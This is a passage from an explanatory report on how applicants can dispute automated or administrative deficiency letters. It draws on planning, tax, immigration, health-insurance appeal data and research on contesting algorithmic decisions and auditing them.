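> Please ask a planning officer to review this reply, and tell me the officer's name. If you still want a survey, please tell me which rule requires it and why it applies here. Please also confirm the date from which you treat my application as valid.

The third answer is based on the two legal tests for requesting such a document. West Devon Borough Council's *What happens if I disagree with your decision?* states that the request must be reasonable for the nature and scale of the project and must concern something likely to matter to the decision.

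If the officer still insists on the survey, Dobson can send the council a formal notice. Central Bedfordshire Council's *Validation Guide* asks applicants to email their reasons before taking this step. *The Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (England) Order 2015* (2015) provides for the notice in article 12, which requires it to identify the disputed item. The council then either accepts the application as valid or confirms its objection.

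If the council confirms the objection, the applicant must wait until the normal decision period ends. She can then appeal on the ground that the council failed to decide, according to Planning Portal's *How applications are processed*. A court held in an older case, reported by Estates Gazette, that a council can't block such an appeal by insisting that the application was never valid. Inspectors decided only 40 of these appeals in five years and allowed 11, according to the Planning Inspectorate's *FOI response 2023037 Article 12 of Town Country Planning* (2023).

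The missing block plan affects when Dobson can appeal. The council has eight weeks to decide a householder application, and because her block plan was missing, that period starts on 12 March at the earliest and ends on 7 May. In a similar example on a Planning Advisory Service forum, the applicant disputes a document and the council concedes, so the eight weeks run from the original filing date. If that had happened to Dobson, her eight weeks would have run from 3 March to 28 April.

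She could not have asked the officer to overlook the block plan. No5 Barristers' Chambers' *Solid foundations avoiding problems with invalid applications* (2025) explains that an application is valid or invalid whatever the council does, and that the council has no discretion to consider an invalid one. North Somerset Council's *Implementing the new application validation rules* (2013), a flow chart for an earlier version of the rules, shows that applicants could dispute items on the council's local list but had to supply the form, fee and plans that national rules required.

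### What each kind of challenge can change

If the reply fails, the applicant may have several other options:

| Route | Who looks at the case | What the applicant can get | Does it stop the clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | The body that sent the letter | A withdrawn objection or a reopened file | Usually not |
| Appeal | A separate unit, tribunal or court | Often a new decision | Depends on the rules |
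| Judicial review | A court | Usually an order to decide again | Usually not, unless the court orders it |
| Ombudsman complaint | An independent investigator | A recommendation, such as an apology, payment or better procedure | No |
| Data protection complaint | The data protection authority | Access to personal data or its correction, and sometimes an order about automated decisions | No |

Reconsideration is the best first step for a simple mistake, because the agency can reopen the file without deciding who was at fault. An appeal helps more when the agency understands the facts but reads the rule differently from the applicant. An appeal may not involve a hearing. For example, if an English council refuses a house extension on its merits, the owner can appeal to the Secretary of State, and the standard letter *Appeal Under S78 Against Refusal of a Householder Application* explains that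 the decision rests on written arguments.

In a judicial review, the court decides whether the agency acted lawfully, fairly and reasonably, but it rarely grants the application itself. Ombudsmen usually expect people to complain to the agency first, and their investigations can take longer than a cure period, so they are more useful for getting compensation or changing a faulty procedure than for saving a permit that lapses next week. A data protection authority can make an agency correct personal data, such as a wrong date of birth, but it cannot grant a pension.

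An applicant may face two deadlines at once, one for correcting the application and another for filing the next challenge. Asking for reconsideration might not suspend either deadline. Anyone who asks for it should also ask whether it suspends each one, and should assume that it doesn't unless the agency confirms in writing that it does.

A US taxpayer can lose a valid refund while waiting for the IRS to reconsider its rejection. When the IRS rejects a refund claim, the taxpayer has two years to sue or receive the money. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, neither reconsideration nor an appeal within the IRS extends this deadline, and such appeals took an average of 337 days in fiscal year 2025, nearly half the period. After two years, the law bars the IRS from paying even a valid claim. The taxpayer and the IRS can extend the period by signing Form 907, but the rejection notice doesn't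 explain how to request this. The IRS sent about 637,000 rejection notices in fiscal year 2025.

### The US right to cancel a tax correction

American tax law gives people an unusually strong way to dispute another kind of notice, the IRS "math error" notice. The IRS can correct what it considers an arithmetical or clerical mistake on a tax return and charge more tax immediately. It announces the change in a math error notice, and typically sends several million of them a year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). For other corrections, the IRS generally has to send a formal notice of deficiency before it charges more tax. Here "deficiency" means unpaid tax, not a missing document.

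A taxpayer who disagrees with the correction can force the IRS back to the formal procedure:

1. Within 60 days of the notice, the taxpayer asks the IRS to cancel the extra tax.
2. The IRS must cancel it. The statute, in GovInfo's copy, provides that on receiving a request it "shall abate the assessment".
3. If the IRS still believes that the taxpayer owes the money, it must send a notice of deficiency, as TXCPA's *New Law Brings Transparency to "Math Error" Notices* (2026) explains.
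4. The taxpayer then has 90 days to take the case to the US Tax Court before paying, or 150 days if the notice went to an address abroad, under Counsel Stack's *26 U.S.C. § 6213*.

Under the statute, a timely request is enough to get the charge cancelled, and the taxpayer doesn't have to prove anything. A 1998 IRS memorandum describes an older practice in which the agency cancelled a charge if the taxpayer could explain that there was no error. The memorandum also notes that the IRS can't collect the money during the 60 days.

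Someone who misses the 60-day deadline generally loses the chance to go to the Tax Court. They then have to pay the tax, claim a refund, and sue if the IRS refuses it.

Agencies could use a similar rule for automatic deficiency letters. If an applicant disputed an objection before the deadline, the file would stay open until an official made a decision and gave reasons. Most applicants want a quick decision, so they would have less reason to dispute letters just to gain time than a taxpayer who owes money. People renewing a licence or extending a visa would have more reason to do so if their old permission continues until the agency decides.

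### What a tax correction notice must now contain

The right to cancel a correction only helps people who know about it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service notes that over five million notices about one pandemic-era tax credit did not mention this 60-day right. Other notices listed several possible mistakes without identifying the one the IRS had found.

The U.S. Congress' *Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act* (2025) sets much stricter requirements. Each notice must:

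- describe the error in plain language, and give the line of the return and the section of the tax code;
- show an itemised calculation of every change;
- print the last date for requesting cancellation in bold, 14-point type, next to the taxpayer's address on the first page.

A list of errors that might apply is no longer specific enough, although a notice may list several errors if the return contains them. The *Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act* (GovInfo, 2025) became law on 25 November 2025, and these requirements apply to notices sent more than twelve months after that date.

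The IRS also had 180 days, until late May 2026, to set up ways for people to request cancellation in writing, electronically, by phone or in person. In June the Taxpayer Advocate Service was still asking it to develop secure electronic options. The law requires the IRS to run a trial of certified or registered mail to measure whether more people respond when it can confirm delivery.

These rules would improve deficiency letters too. The first letter Dobson received could have read, "We did not find a rear elevation in the three files you uploaded on 3 March." She would have known at once that the program had missed page 4.

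### A Canadian application returned for an "incomplete" résumé

Glorilenn Ferreria's case shows what can happen when a letter is too vague to answer. She had hoped since 2020 to sponsor her parents in the Philippines for Canadian permanent residence. IRCC invited her to apply in May 2024 and received her application in June.

On 3 September IRCC wrote that the application was incomplete and gave her 30 days to supply several items, including her parents' marriage certificate and résumés covering every year since they turned 18. She emailed the documents about four days later. On 10 October IRCC rejected the application because her father's résumé was "incomplete", without explaining what was missing. Ferreria asked for reconsideration, and IRCC refused on 29 October.

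On 6 November Ferreria filed two court challenges, one against the rejection and one against the refusal to reconsider it. Canadian immigration applicants need the Federal Court's permission for a judicial review, and the court gave it only for the challenge to the rejection. If she had challenged only the refusal to reconsider, her case would have ended there. An applicant waiting for reconsideration should therefore watch the deadline for challenging the first letter, which in Canadian immigration cases is generally 15 days for matters arising in Canada and 60 days for those arising abroad.

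The government first argued that a court could not review the return of an incomplete application, because a return is not a refusal. The same argument had failed in *Devgon*, a similar case decided on 18 December 2025, according to Green and Spiegel's *Judicial Review for Returned Immigration Applications*. In that case too, IRCC had refused to reconsider the application. IRCC treats a returned application as if it had never arrived, as CIC News' *In landmark ruling, court upholds ability to challenge return of immigration applications* (2026) explains. But Devgon had received her invitation by lottery and might never get another.

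In the Federal Court of Canada's *Glorilenn Ferreria v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), the judge agreed with *Devgon*. The invitation had given Ferreria a legal right to apply, and returning her application took that right away. The programme had since closed, and she could not appeal to the immigration tribunal because IRCC had never decided her application on its merits. In another case, a judge of the same court wrote that whether a returned application can go to court should depend on the facts and the harm to the applicant, rather than on the type of application.

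Ferreria won because neither the letter nor the officer's notes explained why the résumé was incomplete. The government's lawyer suggested the problem was a roughly five-year gap in her father's work history. The judge accepted that this might be right, but nobody could know, and a lawyer can't supply an officer's missing reasons afterwards. The court sent the case to a different officer and ordered IRCC to let the family update their documents first.

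Winning took almost sixteen months from the court filing and led only to a new decision, with no award of legal costs. If the gap was the reason, a short note explaining it might have avoided the court case. An applicant with a similar gap could add a line such as "2009 to 2014: no paid work, cared for his mother", so that every year has an entry.

The judgment treats the return as an officer's decision and does not mention automation. But a program that marks a document "incomplete" could easily produce the same letter, which would give the applicant just as little to respond to.

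### Canada's decision notes

IRCC has included an officer's decision note with most refusals of temporary residence since 29 July 2025 and of permanent residence since 26 May 2026, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). The officer who made the final decision writes the note. Kémy Adé's refusal came about three months too early to include a note, which might have shown her whether the officer had relied on the invented electrical work.

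The scheme leaves out some applications, including electronic travel authorisations and applications on humanitarian grounds. IRCC may also remove sensitive passages from the notes. It describes the notes only as part of a refusal, so someone whose application is returned as incomplete may not receive them. The notes' usefulness also depends on what the officer writes, and Ferreria's merely repeated the letter.

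IRCC advises applicants who go to the Federal Court to state that they have not received the reasons for the refusal, even if they have the note. Doing so lets the court request the complete reasons and check whether IRCC removed anything.

### When is it better to correct and refile?

Correcting the application is usually better than disputing the letter if the defect is real or the missing item is easy to supply. Refiling also makes sense if it costs little, the programme is still open, and the original date doesn't matter. For example, someone who applies in May for a parking permit they need in September loses nothing by refiling.

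Even an unfounded objection may not be worth a long dispute. If the council rejects Dobson's arguments about the tree survey, she can't appeal until after 7 May, and the appeal would take more time. If she wants to build this summer, paying £400 for the survey is probably the better choice. She can still write that she doesn't accept that the rule requires a survey. She would have more reason to dispute the request if the survey cost £4,000, or if its results might lead to further demands.

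An applicant who refiles may lose the filing date, the place in the queue and the first fee. The rules may also have changed since the first application, and Green and Spiegel warn that some people may no longer qualify under Canada's current immigration programmes. Rong could not refile at all, and a new application would have been useless to Ferreria without another invitation. In such cases, disputing the return is safer, with any corrections sent as part of the original application if the agency will accept them.

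Submitting the same files again is unlikely to help if a program misread them the first time. The applicant should change whatever may have caused the error, for example by splitting a long PDF into separate files with plain names. The applicant can also ask whether the agency allows a second application while the first is in dispute. If it does, the applicant can get a new place in the queue without giving up the old one, but should make sure the new application doesn't withdraw the first.

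## How well do appeals correct wrong letters?

An appeal or request for reconsideration corrects a wrong letter only if the applicant files one and can show the mistake. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 automatic letters, and 80 of them contain only unfounded objections. If 10 percent of the recipients of those 80 letters dispute them, and officials accept 90 percent of the disputes, the agency withdraws about 7 wrong letters and leaves 73 in force. If officials accepted every dispute, the agency would withdraw 8. If 40 percent of those recipients disputed their letters and officials still accepted 90 percent of the disputes, the agency would withdraw about 29.

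An agency that wants appeals to correct its errors has to give applicants what they need to prove a mistake, and it also has to get more of them to appeal. Most of the scholarship is about proving mistakes. The best figures on how many people appeal come from American health insurance.

### A right to contest

In their 2021 article *The Right to Contest AI*, the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that people should have a right, modelled on due process, to contest individual automated decisions. American proposals at the time concentrated on regulating whole systems, mostly before anyone used them, and Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right as well. A system with a low average error rate can still get one person's facts wrong, and that person is often the first to notice.

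Legal rights to contest a decision differ in two ways. A law can set detailed rules or a broad standard, and it can guarantee only a procedure or also define what the person is entitled to. American credit card law has detailed rules. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a billing error in writing and can withhold the disputed amount until the card company resolves it, which must happen within 90 days. The GDPR's right to contest a decision is much closer to a broad standard, because Article 22 does not specify how, or how quickly, the organisation must handle the dispute.

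Detailed rules suit automatic letters better, since an applicant can follow them without a lawyer. But a right to reply helps little if no rule determines when the agency must withdraw its objection. The law could easily require the agency to withdraw an objection about a missing document, and keep the original filing date, if the document was in the file on that date. Such a rule is harder to write for a site plan that the agency considers unclear.

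### When an explanation is not enough

A woman whom a lender turns down for a "high debt-to-income ratio" knows the reason, but she can't tell whether the lender counted a loan she has already repaid. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, uses a similar case to argue that laws on automated decisions concentrate on explaining them and neglect the evidence people need to challenge them. A lack of reasons is only one of five obstacles that Stewart identifies. Applied to deficiency letters, they might look like this:

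| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| No reason | The letter calls the application "incomplete" and nothing more |
| A reason, but no evidence | The letter reports a missing bank statement, but the applicant can't see which files the program searched |
| Evidence, but nowhere to send it | The applicant has an upload receipt, but the letter came from a no-reply address |
| Somewhere to send it, but no standard | An official can reject the reply without saying what would have been enough |
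| A successful dispute, but no remedy | The agency admits the mistake and keeps the later filing date |

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields such as employment, credit, housing and public benefits. In the 120 that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference, and the four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

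The gap is too large to attribute to access to evidence alone. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Stewart acknowledges these effects and doesn't claim that access to evidence causes people to win. One researcher classified all the cases, and one of the paper's tables lists 10 losses for people without evidence while another lists 12.

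The way Stewart classified access also favours the study's result. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. People with specific claims would probably do better in court whatever their access. The study is better evidence of where cases fail than of how many more would succeed if agencies disclosed more.

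### What should the applicant receive?

Stewart proposes a right to test the system. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version, change details of the application and see whether the result changed. The organisation would have to use the version that made the decision and allow up to 50 tests. In Stewart's example, a hiring program scores Maria, a 58-year-old applicant, at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

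*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) suggests that this is less conclusive. If two nearly identical applications get opposite results, one result is probably wrong, but it could be the favorable one. The program may have scored Maria correctly and overrated her younger double. The paper proves a similar point about several standard methods of explaining a model. It shows that when an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, the conflict establishes only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case.

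The disagreement matters less in discrimination cases. If Maria's graduation year isn't legitimately relevant to the job, the employer shouldn't use it, whatever score she deserved. For an ordinary mistake, Freiesleben and colleagues have the better argument, because an agency can reasonably ask for evidence about the application it received.

They define that kind of mistake precisely. Suppose a lender wants to approve anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. If x stands for a person's true details and p(x) for the probability of repayment given those details, the lender should approve when p(x) > τ. But the lender knows neither exactly. It has recorded details x̃, which may contain errors, and a model p̂ that estimates the probability, so it approves when p̂(x̃) > τ. A refusal can be wrong because of the record, because of the model, or because x leaves out something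 important. Each possibility calls for different evidence:

- **A wrong record.** The applicant proves that a court judgment belongs to someone else with the same name, and the corrected details would change the result.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The lender could have trained other models on the same data that perform just as well, and some of them would have approved the loan.
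- **Something the model ignored.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay.

Disagreement between models gives a minimum error rate. Suppose seven of ten equally good models reject an application and three accept it. At least three of them are wrong, whichever decision was correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this application. That minimum does not apply to a particular rejection, because all seven models that rejected the application may be right. The disagreement is therefore a good reason to have an official look at the file, but a weak one to reverse the decision automatically.

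Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that people need enough information to justify demanding that the organisation revoke its decision. Counterfactual explanations, such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher", help people plan their next application but are an inefficient way to find errors in data. If the lender has recorded someone else's debt, the statement about income may still be true, and the applicant could work for a year to raise their income without ever learning about the debt. Huang and Grote propose letting people try a limited number of changes of their own.

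All three papers support some form of testing, but they differ on what else the applicant should get and on who has to prove what. Freiesleben and colleagues would also disclose the personal data the system used and how much equally good models disagree. Stewart would make the organisation justify a suspicious difference. Huang and Grote leave it to the applicant to find the error in an individual case, but require developers and agencies to show that the model as a whole is reliable.

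Most people who receive a deficiency letter need something simpler than testing. An applicant whose payslip the program missed needs a list of the files it searched and what it recognised in each. Testing helps when the applicant can't tell why a document failed. Companies that register chemicals in Europe can already test against the automatic part of the check by changing the dossier and running the Validation assistant again. An agency that offers a pre-submission check could keep it open to people who have received a letter, which would cost far less than building a separate test system.

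### Guessing at a visa refusal

Applicants who don't get usable evidence look for it elsewhere. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares official documents about Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications with what applicants write online. The official documents were the immigration department's impact assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, dated from June 2021 to September 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups about visitor visas.

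The system uses a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of branching questions. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Applicants never see the tree, so they compare bank balances, property and travel histories to work out what the department wants. One forum post describes a man who needed a visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. He reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and the department refused him partly because his finances were "insufficient". His friend asked the forum, "Is this not enough?" If the department had told him in the letter how much money he needed, and whether it had to cover the whole trip, he could have corrected the application or disputed the refusal.

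The researchers call this gap an epistemic asymmetry, meaning the department and its reviewers can understand the system but applicants can't. They also found that applicants suspected their nationality or earlier visas affected their treatment, while official documents describe one uniform process. The documents rate the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but people posted about job offers, weddings and a pregnant woman who wanted her parents at the birth.

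The three groups made up only about 5 percent of the posts (roughly 160), and the researchers do not treat them as representative. People with a refusal or a long wait are probably more likely to post. The study shows that some applicants guess, but not how often they guess right or whether the sorting system affected any of their cases. Officers decide all refusals, so a vague letter may have nothing to do with the software.

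Guesswork can also create new problems. Das and colleagues point out that advice from other applicants works best for typical cases, and that people may tailor or misrepresent their circumstances to fit what they think the department wants. Officers then have more to verify, which slows down later applications.

The department told New Canadian Media that refused applicants receive written reasons and can request reconsideration. But Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, said there is no formal way to challenge how the system sorted a file, and no simple note in the records showing whether it played a role. Reconsideration may not help with this, because officers don't know the sorting rules, according to the impact assessment. The department sensibly keeps the rules from officers to protect their judgement, but someone else would then have to answer an applicant's question about them.

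### How many people appeal?

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that cover people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. Many expensive treatments require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve them in advance. The latest figures on appeals and their results are for 2024 and come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

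Multiplying the share appealed by the share overturned gives the share of all denials that appeals changed:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or 9.3 percent

That is about 380,000 denials. Another 3.6 million stood because nobody appealed. The same calculation gives very different results for other groups of denials:

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
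| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The nursing facility figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) by HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general. It reviewed 19 insurers' decisions on whether patients could enter a facility for short-term nursing or therapy. Because the overturn rate was very high, HHS OIG worried about the denials that nobody appealed. Overturn rates also vary by type of care. According to ASHE, insurers overturned only 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals.

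KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. But insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the share of all denials that they overturned. The newer data therefore can't replace the 2024 figures.

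### What about the denials nobody appealed?

The appeal success rate of about 80 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many unappealed denials were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a doctor who will help or an expensive treatment at stake. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request, in which case the first denial may have been correct.

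HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* describes an independent review of a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019. From that sample, the inspector general estimated that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, as Fierce Healthcare's *OIG dings Medicare Advantage plans for use of prior authorization* reports. That is much lower than the share of appealed denials that insurers overturned that year, which was more than 80 percent.

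The two figures are compatible. Of every 1,000 denials in 2019, people appealed about 75, and the inspector general estimated that about 130 were wrong. Even if all 75 appealed denials were wrong, 55 of the other 925, or 6 percent, would be wrong too. If none of the appealed denials were wrong, the rate among the rest would be 14 percent. This range is rough because the sample covered one week and 15 insurers, but it is far below 80 percent and still implies that many wrong denials went unchallenged.

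These figures are only an analogy for deficiency letters. Many people who appeal have a doctor's help, while a homeowner usually answers a permit letter alone. Insurers save money when they deny care, and deciding medical necessity takes more judgement than finding a missing signature. The data also don't show which denials involved software.

The most important difference from an insurance denial is that people can easily send what a deficiency letter asks for instead of disputing it. Someone who receives an unfounded request for a bank statement may just send the statement again. That solves the applicant's problem, but the agency records a corrected deficiency and never learns that its program made a mistake. An agency's letters could therefore look even more accurate from its dispute figures than an insurer's denials look from its appeal figures.

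### Do people prefer a human reviewer?

In *What's the Appeal?*, a 2022 study, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had participants choose between processes for reviewing automated decisions. The processes differed in who reviewed the decision, how, and how long the review took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They considered human review with participation the fairest.

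Other experiments suggest that adding a person or an appeal does not always make a process seem fairer. For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described a loan decision to 267 people. People thought the procedure was fairer when the applicant could contest the result, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected how fair it seemed. In a 2020 experiment on social media moderation, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several forms of appeal, and none made the decisions seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants objected to the moderation rules or to automation itself, which an appeal against one decision can't change.

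The results may differ because Lyons's participants compared processes directly, while the others judged a single one. Having a human oversee a loan decision is also different from having one hear an appeal afterwards. None of these experiments measured whether a person corrects more errors than a machine. A friendly official who rejects sound disputes could get better ratings than a program that accepts them. So an agency shouldn't judge its reviewers by satisfaction surveys, but the findings are a reason to let applicants explain their case and to answer them quickly.

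### Designing disputes that correct errors

Disputing an objection should be at least as easy as complying with it. The letter could put two buttons next to each objection, one for sending the missing item and one for disputing the request. If an applicant does both, the agency should record both, so that it can count the unnecessary requests. Disputes should be free, and people who don't use the website should be able to file them by phone or post.

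A dispute should also stop the deadline until an official has answered, much as a US taxpayer's request cancels a math error charge. The agency also needs a deadline for its answer, or it could leave the file open indefinitely.

The reviewer should be new to the case, see the original documents and have the power to withdraw the objection. Medicare Advantage adds a safeguard by automatically sending a case to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its own denial. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to review their denials carefully the first time. That might help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 43 percent for plans on the federal health insurance marketplace, which have no automatic outside review. But the plans also cover different patients and treatments, so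 the comparison doesn't prove that automatic review caused the difference.

A successful dispute should also reopen similar cases. Suppose a program can't read statements from one bank and wrongly rejects 200 applications. If 10 percent of the applicants dispute their rejections and all of them win, case-by-case review corrects 20 mistakes. If the agency traces the cause after the first dispute and searches for other cases with the same objection and the same bank, it can correct all 200, even for applicants who never replied. The search is possible only if the agency keeps the program's output and records why each dispute succeeded. It works less well for one-off mistakes, such as a demand for a survey on an unusual site.

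*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) supports much of this for a different reason. Abiri argues that people may reject even an accurate system if they can't challenge it, and so wants them to have an accessible way to challenge decisions, an impartial second look, published timelines, and remedies that fix the rules as well as individual outcomes. That argument would justify a way to dispute letters even if an agency's program made very few mistakes.

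### Would easy disputes swamp agencies?

If disputing a letter is free and stops the deadline, people could file many weak disputes, and AI has made these easier to write. Etherington (2026), in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem*, describes regulators receiving long, polished submissions that add little evidence and sometimes cite laws or cases that don't exist. A person can produce another submission within minutes, but officials still have to consider each one fairly. Etherington, a lawyer who writes about regulation, gives no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear. She also notes that AI can help people who struggle with writing to explain their case.

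Stewart expects few people to use a right to test decisions, partly because Americans file only about 8 million credit report disputes a year, equivalent to 4 percent of consumers with active credit. The paper cites no source for this estimate, and it may be a poor guide to how many people would contest a deficiency letter. Most consumers with active credit have no reason to dispute their credit report in a given year, whereas everyone who receives a deficiency letter has at least one objection to answer.

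The cost of handling disputes depends heavily on how long each one takes. Suppose applicants dispute 300 of 1,000 letters, and an official's time costs $60 an hour. At 10 minutes each, the disputes cost $3,000, well below the $10,000 it would cost to spend 10 minutes checking every letter before sending it. At an hour each, they cost $18,000. The two approaches cost the same when a dispute takes about 33 minutes. Checking letters in advance can be the better option even when it costs more, because it also protects people who would never dispute a letter.

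Agencies can keep disputes short without making them harder to file. Etherington suggests structured forms, reasonable word limits and a focus on evidence. On a form for contesting a deficiency letter, the applicant could state which objection is wrong, why, and where the proof is. An applicant might only need to write "The rear elevation is on page 4 of Drawings.pdf", and ten pages of chatbot-written legal argument would add nothing. Applicants with unusual cases should be able to ask for more space or a phone call.

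Officials also shouldn't judge the strength of a case by how well it's written. If an agency uses software to sort the disputes, only an official should be able to reject one.

Large numbers of disputes can also warn the agency that a check is faulty. If 300 people dispute the same objection and officials agree with 250 of them, the agency should switch off that check until someone has fixed it. Charging a fee or shortening the deadline would reduce disputes, but the program would keep sending the same wrong letters.

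## How should regular human audits be organised?

An agency learns from disputes only about the errors that applicants contest. To find the rest, people have to review files that nobody has complained about, as some public bodies already do routinely. Two American benefit programmes re-examine random samples of their denials, and German law requires random human checks where software screens tax returns. These audits also cover decisions made by staff, but their methods suit automatic letters because auditors can judge a file without knowing how the program works.

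### Unemployment benefits: 450 denials per state

American states run unemployment insurance under federal supervision, and every state must take part in the Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) programme. According to the National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025), the US Department of Labor uses BAM results to find system-wide problems and prevent future errors.

Each week the state sorts its denials into three lists. Monetary denials are for people who had not earned enough, separation denials are based on why someone left a job, and nonseparation denials cover other grounds, such as not being available for work. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment B-5*, the state draws a systematic random sample from each list by picking claims at a fixed interval from a random starting point. To pick three claims from a list of 600, it might start at number 57 and take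 claims 57, 257 and 457. The Department supplies the random starting numbers, which makes it harder for a state to steer the sample towards easy cases.

Three claims a week from each list come to about 150 a year, or 450 in total. Independent state investigators re-examine each one and decide whether the denial was proper. U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets a standard of finishing 85 percent of the sampled denials within 90 days. The reports distinguish between:

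- improper denials;
- improper denials that neither the agency nor an appeal had corrected by the time the investigator finished;
- proper denials for which the state gave the wrong reason or cited the wrong section of the law.

The rate of uncorrected errors is especially useful, because an overturn rate doesn't measure how many wrong denials appeals leave in place. The letter includes a specimen report for a state called "ZZ", in which 11.55 percent of monetary denials were improper and 10.55 percent were both improper and still uncorrected. These are not real results, but with the specimen's 128 completed cases, the margin of error on the 11.55 percent would be almost 6 percentage points either way. A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem, but would probably miss a rise from 10 to 13 percent.

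### Food assistance: a bad notice counts as an error

In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food, reviewers examine a sample of cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended a household's benefits. They check the decision, the notice and the procedure, and a fault in any of these counts towards the state's case and procedural error rate.

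The national rate rose from 23 percent in fiscal year 2016 to 44.5 percent in 2023, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. That does not mean states wrongly denied 44.5 percent of these households. The 2023 figures break down as follows, and one case can have several faults:

| What reviewers checked | Faults found |
|---|---|
| The decision | 17% inaccurate |
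| Requests for verification | 17% inaccurate |
| Content of the notice | 18% inaccurate; 15% not specific, clear or understandable; 4% missing required language |
| Delivery of the notice | 7% not sent; 4% late |

Requests for verification, which ask a household to prove something such as its income, are the closest thing here to deficiency letters, and about one in six was inaccurate. Roughly 27 percent of all the cases had a fault somewhere even though reviewers did not find the decision inaccurate. An audit should therefore count wrong decisions and bad notices separately, so that the state can give benefits to households it wrongly turned down and a better explanation to those that got a correct but incomprehensible notice.

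USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports a national case and procedural error rate of 43.81 percent, with state rates from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia. Differences in staff competence seem unlikely to explain such a wide range. A single faulty template could put an error in every notice a state sends, and that would be unusually easy to fix.

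States have a stronger financial reason to worry about the payment error rate, which covers only households that received benefits. Wrongly turning a household away does not affect it. The rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, above the 6 percent threshold set by Congress, according to USDA (2026). Grocery Dive reports that states above the threshold will have to pay part of the programme's costs. A state trying to avoid this has a reason to demand more documents and, when in doubt, deny the claim.

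States also set error targets for denials. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* gives a goal of a 1 percent error rate in negative cases, although the state's rate the year before was 53.56 percent. Unless someone is required to act on an audit's findings, the same faults can appear year after year.

### Germany requires random checks by law

German tax offices use a program to flag risks in tax returns, such as figures that differ sharply from the previous year's. The offices may process low-risk returns fully automatically, according to Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025). Officials must check the flagged returns. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* dates the rules requiring this to January 2017.

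Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code makes random human review a condition of automation more clearly than most laws do. Tax authorities must select a sufficient number of cases at random for comprehensive review by officials, because officials who looked only at flagged returns would never learn what the program had missed. Officials must also be able to select cases themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives.

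The law did not ensure that the examinations were any good. The audit office of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate re-examined 488 randomly selected income tax assessments that officials had supposedly checked in full, and found faults in 293 of them, or 60 percent (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). In some, officials had misapplied the law, and in others they had not properly established the facts. They had looked for further information in only one case in five, and had skipped simple checks such as the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace.

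Officials had reviewed the randomly selected cases no more thoroughly than cases where they only had to follow up the program's prompts. The rules required a comprehensive check but did not define it. The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before being trained and had since begun to correct more returns. Audit offices in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems.

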